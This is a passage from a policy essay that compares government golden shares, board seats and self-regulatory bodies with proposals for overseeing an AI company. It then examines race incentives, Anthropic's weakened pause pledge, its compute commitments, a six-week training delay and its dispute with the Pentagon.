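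Comsat had no government owners, but it had the exclusive right to sell Intelsat's services in the United States, according to a 1999 U.S. Senate report. The right was valuable, covered only one line of business, and did not encourage the company to take large risks. Comsat never needed a rescue. Lockheed Martin bought it in 2000, after Congress removed the limits on who could own it.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: private profit, public losses

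Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks. They keep some and package the rest into securities, promising investors that they will make up any missed payments. Fannie Mae was a government agency until Congress sold it to private stockholders in 1968. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970, and its stock became publicly traded in 1989.

Under their federal charters, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid no state or local income tax, each could borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury, and the President chose five of each company's directors. Their securities carried a notice that the United States did not guarantee them, but investors assumed that the government would pay anyway because the companies were too important to the housing market to be allowed to fail.

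Here is how that assumption led to large risks, using an invented company with $100 billion of mortgages that earn 5.5 percent a year:

1. **Cheap borrowing.** Lenders who expect a rescue accept less interest. Wayne Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, estimated in 2005 that the saving was about 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the company pays 5.0 percent when it would otherwise pay 5.4 percent.
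2. **Little capital.** The law required only $2.50 of owners' money for every $100 of mortgages that the companies kept, so the example company borrows $97.5 billion. Lenders who expect a rescue have no reason to insist on more.
3. **High returns.** Before running costs, stockholders earn $625 million on $2.5 billion, or 25 percent. At the higher interest rate they would earn about 9 percent.
4. **Growth.** Every extra mortgage adds to profit, so managers buy as many as they can, including riskier ones.
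5. **Losses for someone else.** If 4 percent of the mortgages' value disappears, the company loses $4 billion. Stockholders lose their $2.5 billion, and the other $1.5 billion falls on lenders or, if there is a rescue, on taxpayers.

Homeowners received only part of the benefit. Passmore estimated that the two companies lowered mortgage rates by just 0.07 percentage points. The companies used some of the money to defend the arrangement, spending $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash.

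By the end of 2007, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had $1 of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed, so a loss of 1.4 percent would have wiped out their capital. They had also lowered their lending standards to win back business from Wall Street. In September 2008 the government took control of both. The Treasury put in about $191 billion and later collected some $300 billion in dividends. Taxpayers came out ahead, but they had borne the risk without being asked.

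The public directors had no special power to prevent any of this. They had the same duties to the company as the other thirteen directors, and their one-year terms gave them little time to learn a complicated business. The Bush administration stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008. A regulator in the housing department was supposed to check the companies' finances, but Congress had given it weak powers and a budget that the companies' allies could attack.

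Some conservatives, including Peter Wallison, who sat on the Commission, blame the government's targets for lending to poorer households. The Commission's majority thought the targets contributed only marginally. The companies' weak capital rules explain more, since they would have been dangerous whatever the companies bought. Still, as Wallison's argument suggests, a public mission can give a company a reason to take risks and a defence for having taken them.

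### British golden shares: a veto that ministers seldom used

When Britain sold state companies in the 1980s and 1990s, the government often kept a golden share instead of filling board seats. A golden share is a single share that lets its holder veto specified decisions.

A minister set out the usual terms of golden shares in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. Nobody could hold more than 15 percent of the company, the government could redeem its share for its face value (usually £1), and shareholders could not change these rules without the government's written consent. Some defence companies had extra limits on foreign ownership or the nationality of their directors. The government's shares carried no vote at general meetings and no say in daily business.

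Britain issued 51 golden shares and still held 20 in late 1998, according to Hansard (1998). In February 2000 a minister knew of only three uses in the previous year, and in all three the government had agreed to a restructuring that the company wanted (Hansard, 2000). The Independent reported that the Treasury had trouble recalling how many golden shares it still owned.

A veto can work without being used, because buyers who expect a refusal don't bid. But British ministers gave way in two prominent cases. They let BP buy the oil company Britoil in 1988 in return for assurances about Britoil's future in Scotland, and in 1989 they waived the golden share that protected Jaguar so that Ford could buy it. As at Reuters, the veto helped its holder bargain, but it protected the company only while the holder was willing to use it.

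European courts then limited the device. The European Commission argued that golden shares discouraged investors from other countries, which European law forbids. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled on schemes in Portugal, France and Belgium, and only Belgium's survived. European Court of Justice's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003) reports the next two decisions and gives the conditions that an approval rule must meet:

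- The government must apply objective criteria that companies know in advance.
- Anyone affected must be able to challenge a decision in court.
- The rule must go no further than its public purpose requires.

The court found that Spain had a good reason to protect supplies of oil, electricity and telephone services, but that its officials had too much discretion. It found no such reason to protect a tobacco company and a commercial bank. Britain did not try to justify its share in the airport operator BAA. It argued instead that the share was a matter of private company law, and the court rejected that argument.

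BAA's shares rose by less than 2 percent on the ruling, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*, so investors did not think the veto had cost them much. Britain changed the company's rules in 2004, and a Spanish-led group bought BAA two years later. After a similar ruling against Germany's protection of Volkswagen, Vander Weyer (2007) wrote in The Spectator that the golden share seemed finally to have "had its day". Britain nevertheless kept its golden shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, and the United States adopted the idea in 2025.

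### US Steel: a veto in the President's name

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in 2023. President Biden blocked the sale on national security grounds, and President Trump allowed it in June 2025 in return for a golden share and a promise to invest about $11 billion.

The US Steel golden share has no financial value, but it lets the government appoint one director and veto a list of decisions. The company needs consent to cut the promised investment, change its name or headquarters, close or idle plants, move production or jobs abroad, or buy American competitors. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) quotes terms that require the consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is President. Under any other President, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House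 said that the share belonged to whoever was President, which contradicts these terms.

In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) gave the veto to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, and the board seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department. Both keep these roles only while they work for the government, unless the President decides otherwise, and neither has protection from removal comparable to a Federal Reserve governor's.

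The share's one known test came in September 2025. US Steel said that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and then reversed the decision within weeks. Accounts of the reason differ:

- The White House said it had stopped the move by threatening to use the golden share, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).
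- David Burritt, US Steel's chief executive, told CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company* that Trump had not vetoed the decision, and that the company had since restarted a furnace there because demand had grown.
- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asked in 2026 whether the government had used the share or influenced US Steel indirectly, answered "a little bit" but indicated that it had not needed to use the share itself, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

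These statements can all be true, because a threat is not a formal veto. Given the timing, the threat probably worked, but it is less clear what it achieved for the workers. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, says that 800 people were about to lose their jobs, but the company had promised not to lay off any of them or cut their pay. The threat may have saved the plant from a slow decline, though tariffs on foreign steel may have done more. Granite City's protection ends in 2027, while the company's other plants are protected until 2035.

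The share does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was the United Steelworkers' main fear. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes labour experts who thought the deal could still help the union, because the company had already made promises that workers usually have to bargain for. One of them, Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" under a President not known for supporting unions. The union later won a tentative contract that included $4.5 billion of investment at union sites, and said this gave workers more security than the government's agreement alone (WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026)).

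The Harvard comment makes the best case for the share. An ordinary security agreement fixes in advance what a company may do, while a veto lets the company explain why circumstances have changed and ask for consent. The comment also argues the share would survive a legal challenge, because courts can't review a President's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security.

A company that needs someone's consent has a reason to stay on good terms with that person, and US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, has repeatedly praised Trump and his tariffs. The golden share would probably fail the European court's conditions, because there are no published criteria for when the government will consent. The comment calls the share an "apolitical" tool, which is hard to accept when its terms name Trump.

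### FINRA and the exchanges before it

The government can also oversee an industry's own regulator, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA, the brokers' body. Several of the 2026 proposals for an AI regulator took FINRA as a model. The idea goes back to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left stock exchanges to police their members. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

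A scandal at the New York Stock Exchange soon showed the weakness of this approach. In 1938 its former president, Richard Whitney, went to prison for stealing from customers and from a fund for members' families. Some prominent colleagues had known of his thefts for months without reporting them.

Congress created a similar system for dealers who traded outside the exchanges, with the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) as their regulator. In 1975 it gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and enforce the private bodies' rules. Even so, the NASD missed a costly practice in its own market. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 leading Nasdaq stocks hardly ever used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it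 could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares could pay $125 extra.

The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules. The NASD had to spend another $100 million on enforcement and give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. The NASD merged with the New York exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

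Cato concludes from this history that private regulators tend to become arms of the government, because each failure brings closer supervision, and that this supervision removes the speed that justified a private body. In the *Alpine* case, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Cato would therefore split the work among several specialised private bodies and leave penalties to federal agencies.

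Nguyen and colleagues are more worried about who pays and who votes. Their comparison with the credit-rating agencies only partly fits FINRA. A bond issuer who disliked one agency's opinion could go to another, but FINRA's members can't, because there is only one FINRA. The competing bodies Cato proposes would bring back the problem of shopping around, and Cato admits that companies might look for the most lenient one.

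FINRA's other defence is its 12 to 10 majority of public governors. Nguyen and colleagues point to fears of "composition drift", in which public governors develop their own conflicts of interest. If one public governor sided with the industry, the board would split 11 to 11, and if two did, the industry would win.

Thomas replies that companies want their rivals to face inspection, so some member will always favour enforcing a given rule. This was not true in the Nasdaq case, where every dealer gained from the wide gap in prices, so no member had a reason to complain. A better answer is his proposal to let the supervisor write rules and punish companies itself whenever the private body does nothing. The NASD changed after the SEC used that kind of power. Thomas also concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same money, staff and speed, but doubts that it would.

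### When public power changed what companies did

In the interventions that worked, an official could block or punish a specific act, someone outside the company had noticed the act, and the official wanted to use the power. All three conditions held for the White House at Granite City and for the SEC after Christie and Schultz published their findings. British ministers often had the power but did not want to use it. The government directors at Union Pacific, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lacked the votes to stop anything and had little reason to object in public.

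Government-appointed board seats did the most harm where they came with public money. They helped make private companies look official without giving the public control, and that appearance was worth billions of dollars to stockholders. Blaming the seats for the 2008 rescue would be too strong, because the Treasury's credit line and the companies' size did more to convince lenders that the government would back the companies.

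An AI company charter that copied the presidentially appointed board seats at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would risk repeating those companies' problems. If public appointees sit on the board, they need a veto over a published list of decisions, and the company needs enough capital to bear its own losses. A disclaimer of government backing would not be enough, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac printed one on their securities and the government still rescued them in 2008.

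A veto works only if someone notices the decision. A steel company cannot secretly idle a plant with 800 workers, but an AI company can shorten a safety test or give an unreleased model wider access without anyone outside knowing. A golden share in an AI company would therefore be weak without inspectors who could see the company's internal work.

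## Whether one company's charter can withstand competitors and governments

Even a guardian with inspectors and a veto controls only the company whose charter created it. Rivals can release models first, suppliers can demand payment, and a government can punish the company for refusing an order.

### The race in numbers

Suppose two companies, only one of them with a mission guardian, each have a new model ready. Each can release it now or spend a few more weeks testing it. The figures are invented:

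- This generation of models will earn $20 billion in profit. If both companies release at the same time, they split it equally.
- If only one releases early, it takes $16 billion and leaves $4 billion for the other.
- An early release has a 2 percent chance of an accident that costs the company $50 billion, or $1 billion on average.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarded company waits** | $10 billion each | $4 billion for the guarded company, $15 billion for the rival |
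| **Guarded company releases early** | $15 billion for the guarded company, $4 billion for the rival | $9 billion each |

Each company earns $5 billion more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and make $9 billion each, although each would have made $10 billion if both had waited.

A guardian could make its own company wait, but the rival would still gain by releasing first. After four generations of models, the careful company would have earned $44 billion less than its rival. It would have less to spend on chips and researchers, and the guardian would face growing pressure to loosen the rules. A law could change the rival's choice as well, because any fine above $5 billion for an early release would make waiting more profitable for both companies.

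A company that waits alone could still help the public. If an accident also cost outsiders $1 trillion, each early release would cost them $20 billion on average. If one company waited, outsiders' expected loss would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion, at a cost to that company of $5 billion.

So the case for keeping up with a careless rival also depends on the rival becoming more dangerous when the careful company falls behind. In the example, the rival's chance of an accident would have to rise from 2 percent to more than 4 percent. That could happen if the careful company's research and conduct had been making the rival safer, but a company that wants to stay in the race has an obvious motive to believe this.

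Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company influences its competitors, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Suppose that being the only careless company costs $6 billion in lost customers and staff. A company that releases early while the other waits would then earn $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it would earn by waiting. But if the other company has already released early, following it still earns $9 billion, compared with $4 billion for waiting. Reputation can keep both companies careful if they start that way, but in this example it cannot end a race that has already started.

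### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules that ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. The wording on pausing has become much weaker:

- The 2023 version said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it.
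- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.
- Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In its summary of a clarification that April, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems".

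According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the new policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If they thought the company was second, it could therefore carry on, however worried they were.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the federal government had done little about safety, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

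Competition and the lack of laws fit the race argument well, but the problem with tests does not. That problem would remain even if a law bound every company, and it would make such a law hard to enforce.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. The company had always kept the right to revise the policy, including where rivals made no similar commitment. That is a fair defence, but many people had understood the earlier wording as a promise to stop alone if necessary, and Anthropic had let them.

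The old policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic did not say in its announcement or version log who approved version 3.0, so it is unclear what the trustees advised. They could not have blocked it through the directors they had appointed, who did not make up a majority of the sitting board until April. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trustees regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the power to approve the reviewers.

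The pledge was also never in the charter. If it had been, removing it would have required both board approval and a stockholder vote. The episode therefore shows how easily a company can change a policy under pressure, but it is weaker evidence about charters.

The policy had some influence while the pledge lasted. Anthropic added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 to comply with it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, though doing so was a much smaller sacrifice than losing a lead would have been. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish such frameworks.

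### Bills that do not wait

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to its business. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace. The article also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue. A company in this position can delay a model for a few weeks, but a year's delay would threaten its ability to pay.

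Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. thezvi quotes Wall Street Journal figures that put Anthropic's commitments at $111 billion for Google's cloud service and $110 billion for Amazon's, both payable "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Leaving that capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion, although in practice Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers.

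The Trust's directors could vote to delay a model, but the company would still owe the payments. Contracts like these limit an overseer's choices years in advance, so the decision to sign one may matter more than any single vote on a release. The Trust receives notice of some major board actions, but whether it reviewed these contracts is not public.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few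 months apart.

Anthropic is using the pause to strengthen its security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Smaller-scale research on abilities continues.

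That research is one reason the delay may gain so little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| The six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate that research |
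| Waiting 60 to 90 days, if a law required it | About 2 months before AI can fully automate that research |

The 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, does more because it would apply to one new model after another. The estimates are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. His group also wants a full pause, so it has a reason to stress how little the delay achieves. Still, postponing one stage of training for six weeks seems unlikely to gain much more than six weeks.

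Outsiders cannot easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains against competitors. A false statement in the prospectus could have brought lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

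Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors did not panic over the delay, but the rise shows little else about their view of it because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

News reports of the announcement mention no board vote and no request from the Trust, so the managers may have decided alone, or the directors may have pressed them in private. The same is true of the longer delay earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later said the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result.

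### Rules for every company

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democracies agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, and that those democracies then seek agreement with other governments. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own. OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluator access, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the access has fallen short of the promise, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

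Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept pace with their abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Like the fine in the example, these rules together would take away much of the reward for going first.

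A company that asks for such a law may also want to shape it. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei's essay, published six weeks later, would let states go further than federal law in most areas. The essay is much stricter than the draft, and a new bill would show which version the company is prepared to support.

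Dave Karpf, who studies technology leaders' public writing, thinks the public should not rely on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

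An American law would also leave out Chinese companies, whose models Amodei puts at most 6 to 12 months behind. He thinks that lead allows time for reasonable precautions. Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, far longer than the lead, so he wants an agreement with China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and check that members complied. If Lifland is right about the timing, domestic law fails for the same reason as a single company's charter, which is that it doesn't bind every competitor.

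### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Talks broke down in late February 2026, the same week Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits.

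In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

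The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is awkward for mission guardians, whose job is to influence what a company does with its technology. A military customer might see a trust with more power over Claude as a greater risk.

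Amodei defended the refusal in public, and the trustees' part in it, if any, is not known. Anthropic accepted a real cost, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks that Anthropic described to investors. But the contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, less than 1 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The label could cost more if military contractors also stopped using Claude. A government can do greater damage than that. In June, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

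### Whether a federal charter would help a company refuse

A Federal Reserve-style charter could make it easier for an AI company to refuse government demands. If Congress wrote a ban on mass surveillance into the charter, the Pentagon could not remove it by threatening to cancel a contract. Officials with long terms would also have less to lose by refusing than a chief executive does. The Federal Reserve has resisted President Trump's demands for lower interest rates even while he tried to dismiss one of its governors.

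A charter's independence is harder to maintain in wartime. In 1942 the Federal Reserve agreed to hold down interest rates on government debt so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply for the Second World War. It regained its independence only in March 1951, after an open dispute with President Truman during the Korean War. Its governors had 14-year terms, yet the Federal Reserve complied for almost nine years, mostly in peacetime. The military would probably make its most important demands on an AI company in a similar emergency.

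The company could also lose its best legal argument under the charter. Anthropic won in California because the Constitution protects private speech from the government. A company whose board is mostly appointed by the president might, like Amtrak, count as part of the government, and would then struggle to claim that the government had violated its free speech rights.

For a company worried about government misuse of AI, giving public appointees a veto over releases is much safer than giving them a majority on its board. The hypothetical Reserve Bank for AI could block a release but not order one, so a company could still refuse the Pentagon. If the President's appointees held most of the company's board seats, they could accept the Pentagon's terms. Congress could protect those directors from dismissal, but the President would still choose their successors.

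### Whether Anthropic's structure made the difference

Supporters of Anthropic's structure can point to sacrifices the company has made. It held back Mythos, refused the Pentagon and delayed a training run while its rivals kept going. Its public benefit status protects directors who make such choices, and since the listing the founders' votes have kept investors from replacing the managers who made them.

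But there is no public evidence that the Trust caused any of these decisions, and the founders might have made the same ones at an ordinary company they controlled. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which managers wanted to go ahead and the trustees made them wait, and no such case is publicly known.

Sceptics can argue that Anthropic's sacrifices achieved little. Its managers gave up the pledge to pause when rivals did not match it, the training delay may have gained only days, and OpenAI was ready to serve the Pentagon. The sceptics have the stronger case on the overall pace of AI. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that even Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does.

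A single company can still reduce the harm its own models do, as in the example, where the loss was halved. It can also press for laws that apply to everyone, and a guardian could do more to help with this than it does now. The Trust could ask to review Anthropic's draft bills before lobbyists take them to Congress, and publish its objections if a bill is weaker than what the chief executive has publicly called for.
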